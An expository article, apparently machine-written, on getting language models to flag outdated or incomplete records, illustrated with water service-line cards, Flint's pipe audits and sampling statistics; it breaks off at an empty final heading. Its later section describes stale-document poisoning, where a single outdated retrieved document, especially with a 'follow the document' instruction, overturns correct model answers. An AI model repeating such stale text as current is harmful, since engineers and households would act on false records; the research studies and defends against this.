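# Teaching language models to flag outdated or incomplete records instead of filling the gap

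## The problem and the terms it needs

Owners of buildings, pipe networks and machines keep records such as drawings, registers, inspection reports and manuals. A record describes a thing as somebody understood it at one moment, and the thing can change afterwards without the record being updated. Engineers have always handled this by digging, measuring or asking whoever was there at the time. Some now also ask a large language model, a program that generates text and can take stored documents as input. The model tends to repeat an old record, or fill a gap in it, in the same assured tone it uses for everything else. It could instead give a flag, which is an explicit statement that the record may be outdated or incomplete, and why.

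Suppose an engineer planning work outside 14 Mill Street asks an assistant about the material of the service line, the pipe that carries water from the main under the street to the house. The utility's only record of the pipe is a register card from 1948 with the entry "copper". The assistant replies that the pipe is copper.

American utilities still use cards like these, which they call tap cards. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on finding lead pipes, *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), includes them among the evidence for deciding what is underground.

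### One card, four states

A divergence is any difference between a record and what is physically there now. The Mill Street card can be in one of four states, and only a correct card causes no problems.

| State of the card | Card and ground | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The entry is "copper" and the pipe is copper. | Copper, according to a card of 1948. |
| Outdated | The entry was right in 1948. A crew put in plastic in 1987 and nobody changed the card. | The card lists copper, but the utility renewed pipes on this street in 1987, so the entry may no longer hold. Check the pipe at the meter. |
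| Incomplete | The material box is empty, or the entry covers only the stretch up to the property line. | The card gives no material for this stretch, and no other record supplies one. |
| Wrong from the start | The clerk copied "copper" from the specification. The crew had laid lead. | The card lists copper. Nobody has checked this pipe, and crews have found a known share of cards from those years to be wrong. |

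The British Health and Safety Executive's *Avoiding danger from underground services*, a guide to safe digging, lists reasons why plans may not match what is in the ground. Draughtsmen make errors, and copying can change a drawing's scale. People move cables without telling the owner. Many plans leave out the connections to individual houses, and nobody may ever have recorded the routes of older services, so the guide warns readers never to treat a missing record as proof that the ground is empty. Less obviously, a plan that gives a pipe's distance from the kerb becomes wrong when somebody moves the kerb.

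Whether a record is incomplete depends on the question it is used to answer. Under US rules, a galvanized steel line must be replaced if it is, or ever was, downstream of a lead pipe. An accurate entry of "galvanized" may therefore not be enough for an engineer to tell whether the line must be replaced. The rules put lines of unidentified material in an official "unknown" category, which most utilities have until the end of 2037 to empty. That category doesn't catch wrong entries, such as a card that lists copper for a lead line. The EPA addresses that risk separately by having utilities expose and inspect a sample of the lines they have classed as lead-free on weaker evidence.

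The entry is the same word in three of the table's four rows. The good replies differ because each draws on other information, such as a note of the 1987 works or a count of how often similar cards proved wrong. Without that information, neither an engineer nor a model can tell the correct card from the one that was wrong from the start. The best available reply is then the same for both, and it would be unfair to mark it down because the pipe turned out to be lead.

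### Answering from memory and answering from the card

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the software picks one and appends it. The probabilities come from training, which Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) divide into two stages in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text that ends at a cutoff date, and it absorbs that text's errors and outdated statements. Fine-tuning then trains it to follow instructions. Model memory is what the model can state after training without being given a document. No step in this process checks whether a sentence is true, and Sharpton and colleagues stress that accurate and fabricated statements come out equally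 fluent.

A model's memory is a poor source for the material of the pipe at 14 Mill Street. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. A model can learn spelling and grammar as patterns because they recur constantly in the training text, but an arbitrary fact that appears once has no pattern to learn. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that a model fresh from pre-training will get such facts wrong at a rate of roughly at least the share of them that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be wrong on at least about a fifth of birthdays. The proof assumes error-free training text, so cleaner data would not remove the effect, although later stages of training can reduce it. Few facts are as one-off as the material of a single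 service line, and most such facts will not be in the training text at all.

In these cases the model often produces a confabulation, meaning a fluent, specific answer that neither the evidence nor the model's knowledge supports. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, the answers were a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme, all wrong. Such variation is typical of confabulation. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, confabulated answers are arbitrary, so the same model may give incompatible ones when asked the same question again.

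The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a system fetches documents and includes them in the model's input. In the pipe example, the utility would scan its cards, and software would split the text into passages and index them. A search component would then rank the passages by how well they match the engineer's question and add the best few to the input. The model generates its answer as before, except that each token now also depends on the retrieved text. It draws token $y_t$ from $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, r)$, where $x$ is the question, $r$ the retrieved passages and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far.

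This is a gain, because "copper" now comes from a card about this particular pipe and not from text about pipes in general. But $r$ stands for the card, and nothing in the expression stands for the pipe itself. Sharpton and colleagues write that tools such as retrieval move the problem of verification without solving it. Retrieval can also do harm. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that a single outdated document can overturn an answer that the model otherwise gets right.

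When the model can see the card, its typical failure is to repeat a bad record rather than to confabulate. If the card lists copper and the pipe is lead, the reply "copper" accurately repeats the card, and methods that catch confabulation can miss this error entirely. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple defence against invented answers, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they do not. On four leading models this reduced the number of wrong answers but also lost some right ones. It would not help on Mill Street, because a hundred attempts with the same card in view would very likely all give "copper". Confabulation is still possible under RAG. If the material box is empty, a model may supply "copper" because most text about houses of that age mentions it.

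### Faithful to the source, and false

People who build RAG systems mostly check the answers for faithfulness. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) define faithfulness as whether the retrieved text entails a claim, and factuality as whether the claim is true. A claim can have either property without the other, and they observe that most RAG benchmarks test only faithfulness.

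The scoring instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), an automated pipeline for testing question-answering systems in companies, show how such a check works. A second model acts as judge. It breaks the answer into separate claims, looks for support for each one in the retrieved passages, and computes

score = (supported claims + 0.5 × partially supported claims) ÷ all claims.

The reply "the pipe is copper" contains one claim, and the card supports it, so the score is 1.0. The score would be the same if a crew had replaced the pipe in 1987 or if it had been lead all along. Under the judge's instructions, the score measures grounding in the evidence, not factual correctness. A better reply may therefore score lower. Suppose the assistant answers that the card lists copper and adds, based on something outside the retrieved passages, that the pipe may have been replaced since. A strict judge would find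 one claim supported and one unsupported, and the score would fall to 0.5.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study of questions that the supplied text only partly covers, applied RAGAS, a widely used faithfulness metric, to twenty replies that the author had labelled by hand. RAGAS gave every reply less than a perfect score, including the five that the author considered free of unsupported claims, and no cut-off separated the good replies from the bad. Twenty replies are very few, but the study's explanation is convincing. RAGAS measures whether a reply stays within its context, which is the wrong test when the context has a gap and the reply should hold back.

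A faithfulness check catches a model reciting a true fact that it never read in the passage, which a correctness check would miss. For this reason, *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which adapts a model to specialist questions in modern Greek, scores the two separately. It also classes an answer as faithful but wrong when the model used the passage but misread it. That category doesn't cover the Mill Street example, where nothing was misread.

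The arithmetic in Fadeeva and colleagues shows where the missing piece sits. They split the probability that a claim is true into two branches:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

In an invented example, 96% of an assistant's claims are faithful to the cards, 85% of the cards are right, and claims with no basis in a card are right half the time. P(true) is then 0.96 × 0.85 + 0.04 × 0.5, or about 0.84. Making the assistant perfectly faithful would raise that only to 0.85. The remaining 15% of claims would be wrong because the cards are wrong, and reading the cards more accurately would not fix them.

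Fadeeva and colleagues estimate P(true | faithful) from the model's own uncertainty, for example the probability it gives to the words of the claim. That suits their purpose of catching models that misapply good evidence (their passages for long answers came from Wikipedia, which they chose as a reliable source). It is much less promising for a bad card, because in earlier work they cite, models gave higher confidence to statements that appeared in the retrieved text, whether or not these were true. For the cards, the estimate has to come from field verification, in which somebody checks the physical thing, as crews did when they compared Flint's pipe records with what was in the ground. The divergence rate is the share of records of a given kind that such checks show to be wrong.

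### Flags, abstention and calibration

A flag is weaker than abstention, which means declining to answer, but the research literature often treats the two as the same. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer but then treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and cautious answers with a disclaimer. On that spectrum, most flags would be partial abstentions. The distinction is still useful to an engineer. "I cannot say what the pipe is" leaves out what the card lists, which is probably right, while "the card lists copper, but it is older than the 1987 works" gives both the evidence and the reason to doubt it.

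Printed records have long carried flags. The Health and Safety Executive reproduces a gas company's plan with a small-print warning that it omits service pipes, that the reader should expect them anyway, and that nobody should rely on the plan more than 28 days after its issue. The 28-day limit amounts to a validity interval, the period during which a statement in a record holds. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a system cannot determine from a document's date of writing when its content ceased to apply. The Mill Street card is dated 1948. If it is the outdated card in the table, its validity interval ended in 1987, but nothing on the card shows that.

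Wen and colleagues also set out a formal rule for abstaining. It considers whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the response is consistent with human values. A low value on any of these pushes the system towards abstaining. If the card's material box is empty, the question cannot be answered from the card, and the rule correctly favours abstaining. If the box contains "copper", the question looks answerable, the model is confident and the response raises no ethical difficulty, so the system answers without reservation. The rule does not account for whether the record is still true, unless a second document contradicts it.

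Models have not been good even at the simpler task of declining questions they should not answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a range of models, now several generations old, on such questions. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions to almost no correct abstentions on another, and larger models did little better than small ones. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, models that answered more accurately tended to be worse at abstaining. Newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests that the ability to answer and the ability to abstain can develop separately.

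A system that flags records can make two kinds of error. It can treat a divergent record as sound (a missed flag), and a household may go on drinking from a lead pipe that the inventory lists as copper. Or it can cast doubt on a sound record (a false flag), and a crew digs up the road unnecessarily. Anyone testing such a system has to count both errors. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* counts both kinds of abstention error because a model that always refuses, or never does, would otherwise score perfectly on one of them, and the same reason applies here.

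The strength of a flag should be calibrated, meaning that the model's stated probabilities should match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 200 cards a 15% chance of being wrong, crews who dig up all 200 pipes should find about 30 cards wrong. But a model could be calibrated and still not help the engineer decide where to dig, if it gave every card the utility's average divergence rate.

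### What documents alone could teach

A second card, for 16 Mill Street, might have the same handwriting, date and entry as the first, even though one pipe is copper and the other is lead. A model that receives only these two cards has no basis for treating them differently, and training can't give it one. We therefore can't expect a model to learn to detect every wrong card.

A model might still learn the more modest skill of estimating how often cards from a given office and decade are wrong. Kalai and colleagues distinguish patterns from one-off facts. A clerk's mistake on a particular card is a one-off fact, but the error rate for that office and decade may well be a pattern, which a model could learn if enough pipes have been dug up to show which cards were wrong. Other documents, such as a later contract for work on the same street, can also reveal an error. Water utilities already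 reason this way about the pipes themselves. If the regulator approves, the EPA encourages them to inspect a random sample of unknown lines and predict the rest statistically, if necessary by neighbourhood where one builder put up the houses at the same time.

Those predictions use data from inspected pipes to produce an inventory. A language model would have to make a similar judgement about records, using whatever documents the search returns, and explain it in words that an engineer can act on. The question is how much of this a model could learn from documents alone, without access to the site.

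## Auditing the records against the site

How much a model can rely on documents depends on how often they are wrong, and people can only find that out by inspecting the pipes. The audit should come before any training, because a flag that is useful at one error rate can be a nuisance at another. Suppose an assistant attaches a warning to every card that lists copper. If a quarter of those cards are wrong, one warning in four is justified, and an engineer may well tolerate the other three. If one card in a hundred is wrong, 99 of every 100 warnings are false, and people will soon stop reading them.

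The developers also need the audit to score the assistant, since a faithfulness check cannot catch a wrong card.

### Drawing a sample and checking it

US rules require utilities to do this kind of audit by inspecting a sample of the lines they list as lead-free, and an EPA fact sheet (2024) describes the steps. The utility first sets aside the lines with strong evidence behind them: lines that its records date to after the lead ban (June 1988 at the latest), lines already visually checked at two points, and lead or galvanized lines that it has replaced. It then picks lines at random from the rest, looks at the outside of each pipe in at least two places, and reports any made of lead or of galvanized steel that needs replacing.

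If the pool contains fewer than 1,500 lines, the utility must check a fifth of them. Above that size the required number rises very slowly, from 322 to a maximum of 384. These figures closely match the standard formula for estimating a share to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. In the worst case, where half the records are wrong, a very large pool needs

$n_0 = 1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \div 0.05^2 \approx 384$

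inspections. A pool of $N$ lines needs $n = n_0 \div (1 + (n_0 - 1)/N)$, which comes to 322 for 2,000 lines. The precision depends mostly on how many pipes the crew checks and very little on the size of the town, so a big city can audit its records with few more holes than a small one.

The sample has to be random because people who choose where to dig usually have a reason, and that reason is often related to the pipe's material. Oregon's guidance on sampling lines of unknown material rules out any selection criterion that could introduce bias. Even a random sample can be biased if some pipes can't be reached. When an owner refuses entry, the EPA has the utility pick another line at random, which maintains the number of inspections but leaves a bias if refusals are more common in, say, older rented houses. An audit should therefore list failed inspections as well as successful ones.

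The check also has to be physical. In Washington, DC, the water utility tested devices meant to identify lead pipes without digging, then dug test pits to check the results. CDM Smith's *Piloting no-dig lead pipe detection technologies* reports that one device correctly identified 1 of the 22 lead pipes that the pits revealed on the private side. But a single vacuum-dug hole can miss a lead segment in a pipe of mixed materials, as Triantafyllidou (2022) warns in *Identifying Lead Service Lines in the Community*. One old municipal code that she reproduces allowed an iron service pipe but required at least 18 inches of lead where it joined the main. A crew that looked at such a pipe only near the house would see iron and confirm a record that wrongly omitted the lead.

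Once the crew has finished, the utility can calculate a confidence interval for the divergence rate. In the EPA's example, a utility must check 341 lines from a pool of 2,150. If 17 of those 341 turn out to be lead, the estimated divergence rate $p$ is 5%, and the usual 95% interval, $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, runs from 2.7% to 7.3%. The pool then probably contains about 60 to 160 lead lines that the utility lists as something else.

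That is precise enough for the whole pool, but judging the card at 14 Mill Street requires an error rate for cards of the same age and origin. If 40 of the 341 lines had cards from the 1940s and 4 of those were wrong, the estimate for that decade would be 10%, with an interval from about 4% to 23% (using the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small counts). A utility that wants separate rates for each office and decade has to sample enough lines from each, usually more than the EPA's minimum.

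A sample with no errors does not show that the rest of the records have none. BlueConduit, a company that predicts pipe materials, describes a North Carolina rule under which utilities whose inspections find no lead declare, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of their lines contain it. This is sound for a large sample, but a utility with 500 unknown lines has to check only 100. If 13 of the 500 (2.6%) were lead, its crew would still find none about one time in twenty, so 100 inspections are too few to support the 1% claim with 95% confidence.

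When an EPA audit finds a lead line, the utility corrects that entry and considers whether the mistake was isolated. If the method behind the entry was at fault, the utility may have to change other lines identified the same way back to "unknown". The audit samples only lines listed as free of lead, so it will never find a copper pipe that the utility lists as lead. Most utilities have until the end of 2034 to complete the audit, and a trade association of water utilities is trying to block the whole rule in court, according to *American Water Works Association v. EPA (Lead and Copper Rule Improvements)*, a page by NRDC, an environmental group involved in the case.

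### Flint's records and Flint's pipes

Flint, Michigan, became known for lead in its tap water after it changed its source in 2014 and failed to treat the new, more corrosive supply properly. When officials looked for the lead service lines, they could at first produce no records. They later found boxes of handwritten index cards in the water department's basement, along with a set of annotated maps, which university students digitized. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) used the records to help predict which homes had hazardous pipes, and compared the city's entries with what crews had found. The table below summarizes their counts. The public part of a line runs from the main to the edge of the property, and the private part runs from there into the house.

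| City record | Lines checked | Copper throughout | Lead in the public part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 1,115 (75%) | 355 (24%) |
| Copper/Lead | 1,076 | 109 (10%) | 922 (86%) |
| Galvanized/Other | 2,094 | 113 (5%) | 1,932 (92%) |
| Lead | 84 | 24 (29%) | 55 (65%) |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 152 (7%) | 1,822 (90%) |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about where the counts come from. The text links them to plumbers' inspections inside homes, while the caption attributes them to inspections and replacements of the line. The caption is more plausible because the inspections inside homes covered only the private part of the line.

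Of the 1,489 lines that the city recorded as copper, 374 were not copper throughout, a divergence rate of 25% (with an interval of about 23% to 27%). But the rate depends on what "copper" meant. The records did not specify which part of the line was copper, and Abernethy and colleagues note that a plain "Copper" may refer to both parts or only one. In 268 of the 374 cases, one part was copper, usually the private one. Only 97 lines, or about 7% of all those recorded as copper, had other known materials in both parts. The remaining 9 fall under "other". Many of the city's wrong records may therefore have been incomplete, describing one part of the line correctly and omitting the other.

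*Flint Water Crisis* (Abernethy, Farahi and colleagues, 2016) had earlier compared the same records with inspections inside homes. Of the 1,586 private parts that the city had recorded as copper, 1,535 (97%) were copper. In the later table, the private part was copper for 92% of the records that said copper, but the public part was copper for only 76%. An audit that checks only the private part, because it is easier to inspect, can therefore overstate how reliable the records are for the public part.

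The "unknown" row is the most instructive for a language model. Only 152 of those 2,034 lines were copper throughout, while nine in ten had lead in the public part. A model that filled the blank with "copper" would have been wrong 93% of the time. Once somebody has checked enough pipes with blank entries, a blank can be quite informative about the rest.

By late September 2016, crews on the first excavations under the city's replacement programme had found lead in the public part of 165 of 171 lines, or 96%. According to the city's records, only 40% of those homes should have had lead in either part. The finding helped convince Abernethy and colleagues that more than 20,000 homes had unsafe pipes, while Congress was debating money for Flint.

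The 96% is not a reliable estimate for the whole city. Officials had picked these homes for high lead levels in the water, and for residents who were pregnant, very young, elderly or veterans, and the addresses were concentrated in three neighbourhoods. Abernethy and colleagues call the homes "cherry-picked". The selection also biases the comparison with the records. A house with a lot of lead in its water is more likely to have a lead pipe whatever its card lists, so choosing houses by their water tests oversamples those whose cards wrongly list copper.

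The larger table has a milder form of the same problem. Crews chose some homes at random, but many others because they expected to find lead, or for political and practical reasons. Between a fifth and a quarter of vacuum-truck inspections also failed because the trucks could not dig through driveways or pavements. The narrow interval around 25% accounts only for random sampling error, not for how the other homes were chosen or which inspections failed.

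The mix of labels also distorts any overall figure. Copper records make up almost half of the city's total but only about a fifth of the lines checked. Of all the lines checked, 75% had lead in the public part. Weighting each row by the number of city records with that label, as counted in the 2016 paper, lowers this to 59%. The weighting corrects for the mix of labels but not for how homes were chosen within each label.

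### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Other towns have reported how accurate their pipe records are, usually as a single percentage. The Water Research Foundation (2020) mentions accuracy as low as 70% for inventories built from historical records such as tap cards. Triantafyllidou's comparison of methods rates the accuracy of record reviews as anything from low to high. That range is fair, but it doesn't help a utility that hasn't checked its own records.

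*Development Optimization of a Systematic Approach to Identifying Lead Service Lines* (Smart, MacRae and colleagues, 2023) shows why a single accuracy percentage is not enough. The study compared records for 159 homes in Bennington, Vermont, with other evidence, including test excavations. The records were accurate for 90% of the 99 homes with lead lines and 3% of the 60 homes without, or about 57% overall. But the overall figure depends on the mix of homes the researchers chose. In a town where only one home in ten had a lead line, records with the same accuracy for each group would be right about 12% of the time.

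*Evaluating the Initial Service Line Inventory and Replacement Plan Processes*, a student project by Crowley, Lavenda and colleagues (2024), cites the same study for an overall accuracy of 64% and a figure of 98% for lead lines. The study's own numbers deserve more weight, but the students offer a useful explanation that record reviews have low overall accuracy because they so often list lead where there is none.

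The Bennington figures also give the chance that the record is right for a known type of pipe, whereas Flint's give the chance that the pipe matches a known record. An engineer starts with the record, so Flint's kind of figure is the useful one for setting the strength of a flag. The two can differ widely. If every wrong record for a lead-free home in Bennington listed lead, about 147 homes would have a "lead" record, but only 89 of them (61%) would have lead pipes. The records would have correctly identified 90% of the lead pipes, yet almost four in ten "lead" records would be wrong.

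### Buried lines that nobody mapped

Service-line audits check what the pipe at a known house is made of, but on a road project the problem is often a pipe or cable that appears on no plan. *Evaluating Utility Data Reliability* (2024) compared ordinary records requests through a One Call system, the service people contact before they dig, with a "Quality Level B" investigation at a site in South Dakota. In a Quality Level B investigation, specialists trace buried lines from the surface with geophysical instruments. The field investigation consistently found more linear feet of utility line than the records requests did.

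This is good evidence that records omit lines, but it does not give a divergence rate. A water main drawn on the wrong side of the road adds the same footage to both totals, and an abandoned pipe still on the plan could offset a live one that is missing. The comparison was also not based on excavation, so the instruments may have missed lines too.

Existing damage statistics are a possible alternative to site audits. The Common Ground Alliance, an industry body for damage prevention, collects reports of struck lines in the US and Canada. It analysed more than 221,000 of them for 2025, according to Compact Equipment's *Common Ground Alliance Publishes New Damage Reporting Data*. Wrong maps or records are not among the ten leading causes listed in Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* (2026). The tenth cause accounts for 2.2% of damages, so the share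 attributed to wrong maps or records must be smaller. The share is similar in Washington State, where the utilities regulator received 2,706 damage reports for 2025. Of these, 52 (1.9%) listed the cause as a line left unmarked because of incorrect records or maps (Washington UTC, 2026).

These figures count accidents, so they don't show that about 98% of maps are right. A map can be wrong for decades without causing an accident if nobody digs there. Some map errors are probably recorded under other headings. In Washington, 201 reports attributed an unmarked line to a mistake by the locator, the person who marks buried lines on the ground before work starts. Locators work from the utility's maps, and Emanuel Paris, in testimony to the House transportation committee, cited Common Ground Alliance work suggesting that better maps would help them work more accurately.

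The choice of denominator can produce a much more alarming number. *New Report Highlights the Cost of Inaccurate Utility Data*, from GPRS, a company that sells underground scanning, used the Alliance's 2022 data and attributed 94% of locating-related damage to incomplete or inaccurate data. Most of that 94% was locator error. Incorrect maps or records accounted for 10% of locating-related damage, not of all damage.

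Changes to construction contracts offer another indirect measure. National Academies' *Minimizing Utility Issues During Construction* (2024) examined 11,803 utility-related change orders from six state transport departments and attributed 23% to inaccurate or incomplete data about where the utilities were. The share ranged from 1% to 28% between states. Some of that gap probably reflects labelling, since the state with 1% put a third of its cases under the vague heading "differing site conditions". In a survey for the same guide, people in the industry rated how often poor utility data caused delays and extra costs, on a scale from 1 to 5. Contractors gave an average of 4.3 and utility owners 2.9, so a developer who asks only the owner of the records how reliable they are is likely to get an overly favourable answer.

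### Drawings and laser scans

An auditor checking a building against its drawings has to decide how large an error counts as a divergence. Some details, such as whether a pipe is copper, are either right or wrong, but every wall stands at least a few millimetres from where the architect drew it. The usual method is to scan the rooms with a laser, which records millions of points on the visible surfaces. Software then aligns this point cloud with the drawing or building model and measures how far each modelled surface is from the nearest points.

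Suppose a scan is used to check 200 walls shown in a building's drawings. It finds 60 walls more than 10 mm from their drawn position, including 12 that are more than 50 mm away, and shows that 2 of the drawn walls do not exist. The divergence rate is 30%, 6% or 1%, depending on the threshold. A joiner ordering fitted cupboards may need the 30% figure, while a fire officer planning an escape route may need only the 1% figure. An auditor should therefore set the threshold for each use before looking at the results.

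Published comparisons of buildings with their drawings rarely give a rate of this kind. They tend to test a scanning method on a single building and report how far the building deviates from the drawings, often as an average. An average deviation of 15 mm could mean that every wall is slightly out, or that nearly all match the drawings and one is several metres out of place. Scanners also record only visible surfaces, so they miss the pipes and cables behind the plasterboard. Developers therefore have no equivalent of Flint's 25% to use for building drawings, and an owner who wants calibrated flags would have to pay for a sample survey that includes opening up some walls.

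### How records and sites come apart

Some records diverge from the site on the day of construction. For example, a crew may hit a boulder and shift the pipe by a metre. The as-built drawing, which is meant to show what the crew constructed, should record the shift. But according to the National Academies' 2024 guide, state transport departments commonly don't require utilities to submit as-built files unless the work departs significantly from the plans, and in some cases they accept a signed statement that it has not. A reader who later finds only the design drawing cannot tell whether the crew followed it exactly or made changes too small to report.

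When somebody notes a change, the note still has to reach the permanent record. In a survey for the National Academies' *Development and Use of As-Built Plans by State Departments of Transportation* (2020), 68% of the responding states had a documented process for producing as-built plans. States most commonly captured changes by hand (86%), compared with 76% for electronic notes and 33% for photographs. A marked-up print in a site office can get wet, be taken home or sit in a box until the person who could read it has retired. If the change never reaches the final drawing, the drawing looks as official as it would if nothing had changed.

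Accurate records become outdated when pipes are later altered. Crowley and colleagues describe replacement crews who dig for a recorded lead line and find newer copper, evidently because somebody replaced the pipe without updating the card. Partial replacements are harder to record properly. In Washington, DC, the utility partially replaced about 15,000 lead lines, often because the owner did not want to pay for the rest. If a card has only one box for material, it will be wrong about part of such a line whichever material the clerk enters.

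Crowley and colleagues estimate that installation records are likely 70 to 100 years old, and some are also damaged, illegible or lost. Records of the customer's part tend to be less complete from the start. In the New England system that the students examined, service cards showed the material of 87% of the utility's segments, while the material of 65% of the customers' segments remained unknown.

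Guesses can later be mistaken for facts. In one of the EPA's examples, a utility has classed the customer's part of a line as lead-free because crews saw lead-free pipes in nearby homes of the same age. That estimate is sensible, but if the register has no column for how the utility reached it, the entry will look exactly like one from a crew that exposed the pipe.

Copying can introduce the same mistake into many records at once, whereas a crew that moves a pipe makes only one record wrong. On Flint's annotated maps, "C" stood for copper, but galvanized pipe appeared as "3/4"", which looks like a diameter. The digitized records also contained pairs such as "Copper/Lead" with no explanation of the order. Abernethy and colleagues found from inspections that the second material usually described the public part. A typist who misreads a symbol like this can make thousands of records wrong in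 the same way. Even a modest random sample is likely to reveal such a pattern, and the utility can then correct the whole group without digging up every street.

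## Measuring what a model does with an outdated document

An audit measures what share of a utility's cards are wrong, but not what an assistant does when it retrieves one. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers know both the old answer and the current one. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published for pipe cards or drawings. The closest substitute is the stale-document study of September 2026, in which Ahmed and colleagues used official guidance and rules that had since changed.

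### How often one document overturns a correct answer

The study covers 317 reversals: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, a doctrine under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Like an outdated pipe card, an older text that explains the doctrine is genuine and was correct when it was written.

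Each reversal has a question, a current answer, an old answer and a document supporting each answer. The documents were very short, little more than a year and a recommended course of action. A model first answered the question without a document. If it was right, its answer with the old document in view counted towards the poisoning rate:

$P = \dfrac{\text{answers right without the document but not with it}}{\text{answers right without the document}}$

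$P$ excludes questions that the model got wrong without the document, so it measures the harm the document does rather than the model's ignorance. Unclear answers count as overturned, but leaving them out made little difference to the main comparison.

Under neutral retrieval, the prompt contained the old document and its year but no advice on how to use it. Llama-3.1-8B then got 30% of 53 previously correct medical answers wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B got 37% of 51 wrong. (Both are small, freely downloadable models, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters respectively.) When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. Developers of document assistants may well use a similar instruction to stop the model answering from memory, in which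 case the higher rates are more realistic.

Calling the old document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% even without the instruction, but had no clear effect on Llama. Keeping outdated drawings in a folder named "current" may have a similar effect on some models.

The rates vary a great deal between fields. These are the figures for four open models under the instruction to follow the document:

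| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not reliably safer, and in medicine they did worse. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly on its own, but it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. It lost only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Those samples are small, but medicine looks like the worst case, not a typical one. Under neutral retrieval, the two small models lost between 15% and 44% of their correct answers in the other three fields.

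When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical document instead, with the same instruction to follow it, models corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong unaided, and no correct answer became wrong. But a model that copied every document would also score 100% on this test, so a high score is reassuring only if the model also resists bad evidence.

Ahmed and colleagues found in a separate test that a search component can prevent some of these errors by ranking newer documents higher. *StaleBench* (2026) examines the same approach for the stored memories of AI agents. This works only if the store contains a newer document, and for 14 Mill Street it contains only one card.

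### A document's date and its validity

As the Mill Street card showed, a reader can't tell from a document's date when its validity interval ends. An old document may still be accurate. In an example from *NuggetIndex* (2026), a paper on retrieving individual facts, a document from 2018 states something that remains true until 2022.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models can handle the difference between date and validity. They took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old rule stopped applying. For each reversal, they gave every model the same old document twice, with the same question, two answer options and instructions. They changed only the evaluation date, when the question is supposedly asked, from before the reversal to after it. The old answer is therefore right only the first time.

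They call the resulting measure the applicability gap:

$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{outdated}}$

Here $R$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. The gap is 0 for a model that always follows the document or always ignores it, and 1 for a model that follows the document only while it is current.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
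|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only dates, the two large models switched from the old answer to the current one for 6 and 7 of the 50 questions. Once the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, they did so for 47 to 50. The small models improved much less, which matters to a utility that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

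Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have the temporal information but don't reliably use it. That seems slightly too strong. If a guideline dates from 2015 and someone asks about it in 2024, those two dates don't determine whether it still holds, and a model can tell that it was reversed only if it knows about the reversal. Part of the low gap may therefore be due to missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning. When the document states the end of its validity, the model doesn't need that knowledge and only has to compare two dates.

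The equivalent for the pipe would be a note on the card that the entry was correct until 1987. A large model would probably use such a note correctly, but someone has to write it, and a clerk who knew enough to do so could have corrected the card instead.

The researchers also ran the two large models on the same question with an evaluation date before the reversal and with one after it, then copied the internal values at the evaluation date's position from one run to the other. The receiving run's preference for the old answer shifted toward the source run's by 23.1 logits in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a shift of 7.8 changes the odds by a factor of more than 2,000. Copying the values around the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, shifted the preference by less than 0.1 logits.

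This result is of limited use because the researchers made that swap at the model's first layer, where it is close to retyping the date. The shifts almost exactly match the effect of changing the date in the prompt. Tracing the effect through later layers was more informative. It identified components that also help the model compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the experiment gives no evidence of a dedicated detector for outdated documents. The experiment used only 20 questions per model, all of which the model already handled correctly.

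The team also found no internal adjustment that would make a model resist bad documents. Pushing the smaller Qwen model's internal state towards current answers restored at most 2 of 14 overturned medical answers, which was within the range achieved by random pushes.

### Old and current text together

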